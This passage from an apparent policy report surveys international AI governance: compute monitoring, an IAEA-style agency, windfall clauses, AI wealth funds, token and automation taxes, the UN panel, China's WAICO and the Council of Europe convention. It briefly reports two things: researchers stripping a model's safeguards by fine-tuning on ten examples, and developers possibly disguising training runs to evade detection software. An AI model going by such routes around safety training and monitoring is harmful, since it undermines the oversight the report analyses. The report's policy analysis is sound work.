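| Cloud providers' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Yes | Omit companies' private data centres |
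| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job looks like training | Yes, with a cooperative provider | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Electricity monitoring | Large groups of chips | Roughly | Confuses AI with other heavy computing |
| Confidential hardware lists | Every chip at a site | No | No agency can demand them |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing took place | No | No working prototype |

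The database would work like a system at the IAEA that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company. It would help small countries most, since they have few analysts of their own.

Krawec recommends combining public information, companies' own reports and independent measurements, because each can expose errors in the others. If a developer declares 50,000 chips at a site and each uses one kilowatt, including cooling, the site should draw about 50 megawatts. If the grid operator records 80 megawatts, the developer may have 30,000 undeclared chips. Inefficient cooling or an unrelated customer in the building could also explain the difference, so an inspector would need to visit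 before accusing the developer.

False alarms are a problem for automated checks too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests. If 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs were training runs, software that classified each kind of job with 95 percent accuracy would catch 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors would have to examine all 68. A developer that disguised its training run might escape detection.

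A customer can also avoid reporting rules by splitting a job among providers. If providers must report anyone who uses ten million chip-hours, a customer could buy four million from each of three companies in different countries, and none of them would have to report it. An international body could detect this by combining the companies' records, but only if all three countries gave it access.

Meters built into chips could measure computing wherever it takes place. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each block stops working when its allowance runs out. Together the blocks would occupy less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100. But one estimate is that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip companies started in January 2027, the meters would be ready for use in mid-2032 at the earliest. A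 treaty that took effect sooner would have to rely on inspectors, seals and records.

The paper recommends hardware that reveals tampering, because a determined government could alter any chip. Similarly, IAEA seals can be broken, but inspectors can see when one has been. So far, the European, American and British approaches to training thresholds have all relied on figures that companies report themselves.

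### Training and deployment

Training a frontier model uses many chips for months, so inspectors have a large operation to look for. Deployment is more scattered. A company can run copies of its model in many countries, and if it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the developer.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that rules based on the size of a training run miss much of the further training done on existing models. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, and have done so with both a closed model and a downloadable one. A training run this small would fall below any computing threshold.

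Gomes argues that restricting downloadable models would not solve the problem either. Only 30 countries host public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs, and for other countries a downloaded model may be the only one they can run themselves. If they lost legal access, some users would turn to smuggled chips or providers with less oversight. American authorities have broken up one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. Gomes would let models circulate and put safeguards in the hardware, which an institution with functions like the IAEA's would oversee. This would preserve more countries' independence, but it needs many of the same unfinished chip technologies, and billions of older devices would lack them.

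Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This is a strong objection to an agency that tries to track every copy of every model, but it applies less to one that monitors the largest training runs and tests the newest models before release. That monitoring and testing would at least give governments time to prepare.

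AI causes job losses almost entirely through deployment, so an inspector at a data centre in Texas could learn nothing about an insurer in Portugal that replaced its clerks. A body concerned with incomes would need payroll and payment records, some of which could come from cloud billing data. An agency could protect individual customers by publishing only totals by country and industry, which would still help governments see where wages, and the taxes on them, might fall. The totals would omit models that companies run on their own machines.

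### One agency or several

A single agency could offer poorer states computing power, training or money in return for accepting inspections and common rules, similar to the IAEA's bargain on nuclear technology. If separate bodies handled the benefits and the inspections, a government could take the first and avoid the second. A single agency would also be easier for small countries to follow, since a ministry with five AI specialists can't attend ten sets of negotiations.

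Having several bodies also lets companies choose their regulator. If governments accept a model certificate from any of three organisations, a developer will apply to the cheapest or most lenient. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on one minimum test, but that would require some of the central coordination they had hoped to avoid.

One argument against a single agency is that it would be hard to create. The United States and China would have to agree on its powers, and a dispute over chip exports could hold up unrelated work such as incident reports. A company that captured the agency would influence all of its rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) thought that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that locking in a bad structure might be worse than fragmentation. Treaty definitions are hard to change, and a computing threshold could be out of date before enough states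 had ratified the treaty.

Inspecting frontier training and compensating for job losses also require different members. Inspection mainly requires the few countries that host the developers, the largest data centres and the makers of advanced chips. Job losses could occur anywhere, and the countries with the least power over developers may have the greatest need for compensation. A body small enough to negotiate inspections quickly would exclude most of those countries. Working through the UN General Assembly would include them, but the United States might not take part.

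Governments could begin with a small inspectorate and a separate body with wider membership to handle access to AI and its economic effects. The inspectorate would need to share its main findings with all countries. Otherwise, countries outside it would have to trust their rivals' account of the risks. To keep safety and benefits linked, the wider body could reserve some benefits for countries that accept the safety rules. It would also need its own income, so that developers or their home governments could not withdraw the funding for help promised to displaced workers.

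## Designs for sharing AI profits

One possible source of income for such a body is the windfall clause, a promise to pay that companies would sign before anyone knows which of them will become extremely rich. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out how to make this promise legally binding. OpenAI helped fund the work. A company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would spend the money for the public's benefit and could sue the company if it didn't pay.

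### How the windfall clause works

The amount depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Using a share allows for economic growth, since a profit that is enormous today may be ordinary in a much larger economy. The illustrative rates rise in brackets, like an income tax. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion.

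| Profit as a share of world product | Profit in dollars | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. The chipmaker Nvidia would owe something now. It earned $65.3 billion after tax in its latest quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026, or about $261 billion a year at that pace. In billions of dollars, its yearly payment would be

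$$1\% \times (261 - 120) \approx 1.4$$

That is 17 cents for each person on Earth. The actual payment would be somewhat higher, because the clause applies to profit before tax. If Nvidia pays a sixth of its profit in tax, it would owe $1.9 billion under the clause, or 23 cents a person.

The payment is small mainly because the rate is low. With no threshold at all, 1 percent of $261 billion would still be 31 cents a person, while a 20 percent rate above the existing threshold would yield $3.40 a person. The rate is deliberately low because small early payments would give companies and distributors practice, and a company that had already paid would find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound. Large payments begin when a company's profit exceeds 1 percent of world product. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about a tenth of it, $251 billion, or $30 a person.

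The clause therefore insures against one company taking over much of the economy, but does little if large gains are spread across many companies. Ten companies that each earned $108 billion would owe nothing, while a single company with the same combined profit would owe $9.6 billion. A bank that saved a few billion dollars by replacing its staff with AI would also owe nothing.

Profit is also an awkward measure of what frontier developers should owe. A developer that runs at a loss owes nothing, however much its shares are worth, and a profitable one can lower its bill by spending more on research and chips. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using a company's market value instead, which managers can't push down without upsetting shareholders, but then a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit. Alternatively, a company could give a nonprofit bonds that turn into shares once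 the company's profits pass the threshold, so the nonprofit would receive part of all later profits.

### Why a company might sign

*The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), estimates what signing would cost. The example is a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 and then owing $488 billion a year. With future payments discounted at 10 percent a year and weighted by that 1 percent chance, the paper's estimate of the cost in 2019 is about $650 million. Ordinary discounting over 41 years gives a figure closer to $1 billion, but a large company could afford either sum. In return, it might gain goodwill, hire researchers more easily, and face less hostility from governments.

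This argument has weakened as AI companies have grown. For a company with a 20 percent chance of reaching the same profit within ten years, the same method gives a cost of signing of about $376 billion. The legal case weakens too. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law allows directors to give away company money if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts would judge the clause by its expected cost at the time of signing, which supports signing only while that cost is low.

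Investors may also prefer a rival that hasn't signed the clause. A global coordination body could ask every frontier developer to sign at once, but if signing were a condition of doing business, the clause would work much like a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. They defend the clause because it needs companies' consent rather than a legislative majority, and because the money could go abroad, whereas taxes mainly benefit the country that collects them.

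### OpenAI's industrial policy

OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) in April and called its ideas "early and exploratory". Governments would carry out most of them. The main proposal for sharing profits is a public wealth fund. It would hold shares in AI companies and in other companies that adopt AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue.

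AI companies would contribute part of the fund's starting money, but OpenAI leaves policymakers and companies to work out how. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Altman has suggested elsewhere that every company above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value each year. A company worth $1 trillion would give the fund $25 billion in shares in the first year, and after ten years the fund would own about 22 percent of the company. Unlike the windfall clause, this method would also collect from developers that make no profit.

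OpenAI also suggests changing what governments tax. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* reports the company's warning that AI could erode the tax base for programmes such as Social Security, the American state pension. OpenAI's suggested remedies, quoted in Fortune (2026), are higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI, and perhaps taxes on automated labour.

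Suppose a country's national income is 100, split evenly between wages, which the government taxes at 25 percent, and other income, which it taxes at 10 percent. The government collects 17.5. If wages fall to 40 and other income rises to 60, it collects 16, and it would have to raise the tax on other income to 12.5 percent to make up the difference.

Displaced workers would also need help before such reforms took effect, because they would still have to pay rent while waiting for a legislature to approve new benefits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists fast-response safety-net programmes among OpenAI's proposals.

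#### Who pays and who gains

In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, University of Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the public would pay for OpenAI's plan while the company gains. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI asks governments to subsidise access to AI and speed up the building of energy infrastructure, both of which would help it sell more. Governments would also take on safety research that OpenAI once promised to do itself. Salvaggio calls the wealth fund's mechanism vague and compares it to enrolling every citizen in a mutual fund for generative AI.

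Salvaggio also compares the plan with OpenAI's 2024 lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that included outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster, all of which resemble ideas in the plan. Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to a state making these rules, or to the details. Gardels is more sympathetic and considers the plan more ambitious than anything American politicians had produced, but warns that companies' proposals tend to serve their own interests.

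The criticism about subsidies is strong, because OpenAI would benefit from cheaper power even if the fund never paid anyone. It is weaker against a fund that takes shares from the companies, since existing shareholders would bear the cost. The number of shares OpenAI would give up is unspecified.

In August OpenAI followed up with research grants for 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Several address gaps in the original plan. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, will compare ways of taxing an economy in which wages matter less. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027. The grants average about $71,000 in cash, which can pay for a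 study, but they do not yet share any profits.

### A fund that owns half the industry

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more forceful version of the wealth fund in June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts to issue enough new shares to give the public half of their equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. It would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued shares to anyone else, so the public's half could not shrink. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations first.

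Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could pay out 5 percent a year. Columbia Gorge News calculates that this would be $350 billion, or about $1,045 per American. These amounts depend on current share prices, which could fall if investors expected the government to take half of each company.

The fund could also run short of cash, because growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none. If its shares paid dividends of 1 percent, it would receive $70 billion a year, or about $209 per American. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares, but it would need to do so or receive higher dividends to pay each American $1,045.

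Half the votes would give the public influence as well as money. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would appoint directors to company boards. Those directors could put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of shareholders' returns without fear of a lawsuit. However, the bill would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies' conduct. The commission could press each developer to be careful, but it probably couldn't arrange the kind of joint slowdown that Gan modelled.

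Ownership could also make the public less willing to accept strict rules. If a safety law lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the promised payment would fall by about $105 per person. Voters who rely on that payment might side with the companies. A fund that invested across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce this conflict because less of its income would come from AI developers.

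Some on the right also support public ownership. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies, Tom's Hardware reported. In their economic argument for public ownership, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) say that shares bring in little if AI disappoints and a lot if AI transforms the economy, which is when taxes on wages would bring in less. A government that bought shares early would therefore have a kind of insurance against losing its tax base.

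### Taxing profit, compute, usage or automation

A tax can raise money to help displaced workers, slow down their replacement, or do some of both. In the earlier insurer example, a foreign developer's $10 million system, which costs $2 million in computing, replaces $30 million in clerks' wages. Four taxes would affect this deal differently:

| Tax | Yield | Who collects it | Who probably bears it | How to avoid it | What it discourages |
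|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on profit | $1.6 million | The country where the developer books its profit | Mainly its shareholders | Book profits in a low-tax country | Some investment |
| 20% on compute | $0.4 million | The country with the data centre | AI buyers and data-centre owners | Build data centres elsewhere | Building data centres |
| 10% on model usage | $1 million | The insurer's country | The insurer and the developer | Run a downloaded model in-house | Useful and harmful AI use alike |
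| 10% on replaced wages | $3 million | The insurer's country | The insurer and its customers | Cut hiring instead of dismissing staff | Replacing workers |

The yields depend on the tax rates, which are invented. Whatever the rates, the clerks' own country collects only the last two taxes, while the first two go to the countries where the profit is booked and the chips are located.

Automation taxes, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour, target displacement most directly, but it is hard to identify which jobs have been automated. A tax triggered by layoffs would miss the drop in hiring in the American payroll data. It would also favour new companies that used AI from the start and had nobody to lay off.

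#### The token tax

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge business customers per token. If a customer's tokens cost $100 and the tax rate is 10 percent, the developer owes $10 to the government of the country where the customer is. A country with no AI companies could therefore collect revenue from AI.

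Cloud companies would check the developers' reports against their own records. If they couldn't count the tokens from outside the model, they would charge a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, the developer would have to open its model to auditors. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't work yet, so their rating of token taxes as highly auditable seems premature. A company can also avoid the tax by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines, which could leave small businesses paying a tax that large ones avoid.

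A more basic problem is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use. They would tax only final consumption, so a person who pays for a chatbot would owe the tax, but an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would not. They argue that taxing business use would discourage investment. But they also want to remove companies' tax incentive to choose AI over people, and a token tax can't do that if it exempts employers.

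Irwin and colleagues compare a token tax with a tax on computing operations. If better software lets a developer produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, a compute tax brings in half as much. They argue that a token tax would bring in the same amount. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a tax set as a percentage of the price falls whenever tokens get cheaper. A fixed charge would tax the same sentence more in some languages than in others, because some languages need more tokens, so they would vary the rates by language.

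#### Consumption or capital

Korinek and Lockwood agree with taxing final consumption. They argue that while people still buy most of what the economy produces, general consumption taxes are a better replacement for wage taxes than taxes on chips or robots. A tax on chips discourages building more of them, which lowers future output. Korinek and Lockwood therefore partly disagree with OpenAI, which would rely more on taxing capital. They do favour taxing rents, meaning profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. In theory, a government could take almost all of a monopolist's rents without discouraging production, but officials would struggle to tell rents from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

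Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they earn. With a 10 percent tax on spending, a household that earns and spends $30,000 pays $3,000, or 10 percent of its income. One that earns $1 million and spends $300,000 pays $30,000, or 3 percent. If the government splits the money equally between them, each gets $16,500, and the poorer household ends up $13,500 better off. The fairness of the tax therefore depends on how the government spends the money, but a worker in another country whose job disappears gets none of it.

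Their advice changes in a more extreme future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Taxes on wages and consumption would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how patient people are. If people value a benefit next year at 96 percent of the same benefit today, the government should take 4 percent of the capital each year and leave the rest to grow. With different assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, and a 20 percent return on capital, the best rate is about 11 percent.

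The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that campaigners for a compute tax rely on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. A tax with a high threshold would partly meet this objection, because it would take effect only if AI profits became very large. Revenue is uncertain for the same reason. Neither Korinek and Lockwood nor Irwin and colleagues estimate how much their taxes would raise, and the latter call for simulations of how much of the cost developers would pass on to customers. As a rough guide to scale, a charge of one cent per chip per hour on ten million chips in constant use would raise $876 million a year.

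### Who counts as a beneficiary

Most of this money would stay in the country where the AI companies are based. Sanders's fund would pay for a decent standard of living for people in the United States, and The Next Web describes OpenAI's fund as paying American citizens. Workers in other countries who lost their jobs to American AI models would receive nothing from either fund.

The reasoning behind Sanders's bill would also support sharing AI profits with people outside the United States. The bill's opening findings describe AI as the product of "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. A Kenyan novelist whose work helped train a model contributed to it in the same way as an American one. If the fund divided its $350 billion a year among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $42 a year. That would mean little to most Americans,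 but it is two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, because inventions draw on knowledge that people in many countries built up over centuries and because nobody chooses where to be born. They also appeal to human rights, the good that technology could do, and unfair rules in the world economy. They admit that some of these arguments have limits. For example, the human rights argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and most uses of AI are not yet necessary to meet them.

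Developers can share benefits in forms other than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall that in 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free. By contrast, a family of London surgeons in the 17th century kept the obstetric forceps secret for generations, while mothers and babies died. Volvo could afford to share its design because it made its money selling cars, whereas a frontier AI developer that gave away its best model would be giving away its main product.

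### Money, chips or shares for other countries

A global fund could collect money through windfall clauses, national contributions or a small share of an AI tax. The World Internet Conference experts cite the Global Environment Facility, through which countries finance environmental projects in poorer ones, as a precedent for the AI development funds they propose. Such funds usually pay for projects rather than lost wages, and they depend on contributions that governments can cut. A fund that relies on future profits could end up like the seabed scheme, with rules for sharing revenue that hasn't arrived.

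Shared compute would be easier to start because public computing centres already exist. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends pooled facilities that development banks and donors would help pay for, with an explicit duty to serve developing countries. Projects in the public interest would get priority, under published criteria and independent review. Users could move their work to another provider, so no country would become dependent on one data centre. Shared compute could help a university in Ghana adapt a medical model to local languages, but like other forms of access, it would not replace lost wages.

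Giving other countries shares in AI companies is the closest substitute for giving them the profits themselves. A government that adopted Altman's levy of 2.5 percent a year, paid in shares, could pass a tenth of those shares to a fund for other countries. If the companies covered were worth $10 trillion, the fund would receive $25 billion in shares in the first year. The fund would keep its shares even if a later government ended the levy, which makes them more dependable than yearly aid. But the American government would probably refuse to let foreign states vote on how a frontier developer runs its business. Non-voting shares would be easier to accept, though they would give other countries no say over safety or layoffs.

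Any global fund would also have to decide how to divide the money. Nvidia's hypothetical $1.4 billion, shared equally among the UN's 193 members, would give each country about $7.3 million. That is half a cent per person in India and more than $700 per person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. Dividing the money by population would give everyone 17 cents. The fund could also give more to poor countries. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this choice open. They suggest that the public could elect some of the fund's managers, that international organisations could have a say, or that individuals could challenge its spending in court.

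One proposal for a profit-sharing fund would encourage companies to sign by letting them influence how the fund spends their money. This could be risky if the fund's managers wanted to help workers whom those companies had displaced. The Montreal Protocol's fund requires its decisions to have the support of a majority of rich countries and a majority of poor ones. An AI fund could apply the same rule to countries that host AI developers and countries that don't, and let companies comment but not vote.

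## The record of international AI bodies and agreements since 2023

Since 2023, governments have set up a scientific panel, negotiated two treaties that few or no countries have ratified, and made several voluntary promises. They have not yet created a global fund for sharing AI profits or an international body with the right to inspect frontier developers.

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France widened the agenda to include investment, public-interest AI and work. The closing statement named labour markets among its priorities but imposed no obligations, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi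 in February 2026, and concentrated on access to AI and its uses in development. By then, the summits focused more on poorer countries' concerns and less on the fear of catastrophe that had brought the United States and China together at Bletchley.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. Neither body can write binding rules. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, observed after the Dialogue's first session that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

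The panel's 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. At that pace, the agents' capacity will be about three to six times as large by May 2027, when the Dialogue meets again.

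Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. The UN's climate panel follows a similar rule. The rule is riskier for AI because, as the AI panel itself warns, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. A minister who reads that control methods are falling behind still has to decide, without advice from the panel, whether to delay a model's release. The panel does plan a brief on how well different governance instruments work, from which governments could learn what has succeeded elsewhere without being told what to adopt.

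Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the first report does not establish the panel's independence. The experts in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that outsiders can see little of how frontier developers handle risk internally, beyond the documents companies choose to publish. The panel can't demand more, so even members with no ties to industry have to rely on industry for much of their evidence.

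The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. It records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills so that developing countries can build and govern AI as well as use it, but nobody promised the money. Lost jobs and wages are not among the recurring themes that CADE lists, although one of the four main sessions dealt with AI's "opportunities and implications", which could include them.

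Only governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultation before the meeting. Wanting more AI is compatible with wanting safe AI, but the two goals compete for a small budget and two days of speaking time a year.

The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres asked in November 2026 for a global framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to organise most of the negotiations. The Dialogue's last scheduled session is six months before the deadline. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, governments will need another forum to finish the negotiations.

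Another UN-linked body includes companies as formal members. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union's secretary-general, Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Companies can easily support that goal because each person who comes online is a possible customer. Members would find it harder to agree on subjects where their interests diverge, such as who should pay when AI replaces a country's call centres.

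### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built a more formal institution than the UN's. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

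SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of the members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU member. A Chinese research centre estimates that these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population, though the total from national figures is closer to 40 percent.

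Countries had different reasons to join or stay out. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, suggests that India stayed out partly because Pakistan is a member, and that Kenya and Ethiopia signed because they owe China for large infrastructure projects. Members also want things that China can supply. Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

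#### What WAICO can do

The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI. Magliveras's article-by-article analysis lists its functions as matching supply with demand among members, building skills, coordinating rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and cooperating with the UN and other organisations. For example, WAICO could help Zambia's health ministry find a company that makes software for reading X-rays. The company would probably be Chinese, since most other members have little AI industry.

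None of these functions involves inspecting developers or penalising members. One of WAICO's aims under the treaty is to address AI's "risks, challenges and impacts", which is broad enough to cover unemployment, but none of the purposes Magliveras describes specifically mentions jobs or incomes.

A Council of all the members takes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must attend for a meeting to be valid. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting:

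| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

In an organisation with 38 members, 18 could adopt a decision for everyone if 12 others were absent. With full attendance, 13 votes could block a decision, so the 13 African members on SESEC's list could do so by voting together. Magliveras describes no Chinese veto. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying much of the technology and money.

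The first row of the table matters because the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to ratify. Once two more countries ratify, WAICO can start work, and China and one partner could take every decision. If abstentions don't count as votes, as is usual, one member could decide alone when only two attend and the other abstains. Magliveras warns that such a small organisation would defeat its own purpose. The risk would shrink as more signatories ratified, but decisions made in the first months, such as the rules of procedure, could last much longer.

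WAICO's members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and a special one for the least developed countries. The organisation can also earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's aims. If a Chinese developer offered to pay for training 10,000 civil servants using its own models, the training would be useful, but it would also accustom them to one company's products. The Council would have to decide whether that distorted the organisation's aims.

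#### Whether WAICO offers more than display

Several experts in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues considered WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They pointed to its lack of Western members and the small number of African ones, which has since risen from 10 to 13. One suggestion was that Chinese companies have helped other countries more by publishing their models than Chinese diplomats have through agreements. Hárs adds that the public could not read the treaty when countries signed it. Guterres attended the ceremony but did not explicitly endorse the organisation.

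The critics are right that nobody has yet committed a specific amount of money, training or computing power, but they may underrate the institution itself. When WAICO was still a proposal, Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for formal structure. The treaty now covers all five features they scored. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles, and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them. Binding principles would require members to accept limits on what they do at home, though, and SESEC notes that the organisation emphasises national sovereignty. An early test will be whether Cambodia gets any of the computing power its prime minister asked for.

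WAICO could have a large commercial effect even without binding rules. If its members adopted technical standards written around Chinese models, an American developer would have to pay for extra tests or changes before selling to them. SESEC raises the possibility that an organisation open to all will spread Chinese-led standards in practice. The G7's standards could favour American companies in the same way.

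Chinese officials present their country as an open partner and the United States as a gatekeeper. According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese institute contrasts American export controls with Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download without geopolitical conditions. The pursuit of profit may reduce this openness. The experts who met in July noticed that commercial pressure was leading Chinese companies to start releasing some models in stages instead of publishing everything at once. A government that plans its public services around free Chinese models is therefore relying on a business strategy that could change.

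### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only binding treaty that sets rules for how governments treat people affected by AI. WAICO's treaty creates an organisation but sets no such rules. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiations. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains that states that ratify it accept a legal duty to ensure that people develop and use AI in ways that respect human rights. The duty covers a system from design to retirement.

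Negotiators made large exceptions to reach consensus. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt too. A government must apply the rules to its own agencies and to companies that act for them. For other companies, it can apply either the convention's rules or different measures with the same aim. A frontier developer that sells a chatbot to insurers could therefore face strict duties in one member country and mild ones in another.

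The analyst Nick Reiners says that, because of the security exception, the convention would not affect how Israel uses AI to select targets in Gaza. He also thinks the treaty is less binding than its signatories suggest, because countries choose whether to join, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Nearly every treaty is voluntary in this way. The exceptions are a more serious weakness because they cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI and let each country decide how to handle much of the private sector.

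The convention takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. When Magliveras checked after the Shanghai signing, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The EU has been preparing to join, and the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) dates from July 2025. The EU would count toward the five, but it is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three national governments would still have to ratify.

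The convention could do most for economic security in public services. If a welfare office's software wrongly stopped a disabled person's payments, the convention could oblige the government to explain the decision and provide a way to challenge it. It would not help a clerk whose employer replaced her with software that worked well.

The EU's AI Act regulates companies more directly than international agreements do, but in 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. These systems include software that employers use to hire and evaluate workers. The act's transparency rules took effect on schedule in August 2026. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but job applicants must wait longer for protection against faulty screening tools.

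### The G7 process and Pax Silica

Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, developers answer questions about how they follow its voluntary code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nobody inspects the companies to check the answers. Companies get a public record they can show to customers and regulators, and governments get information they would otherwise have to request from each developer.

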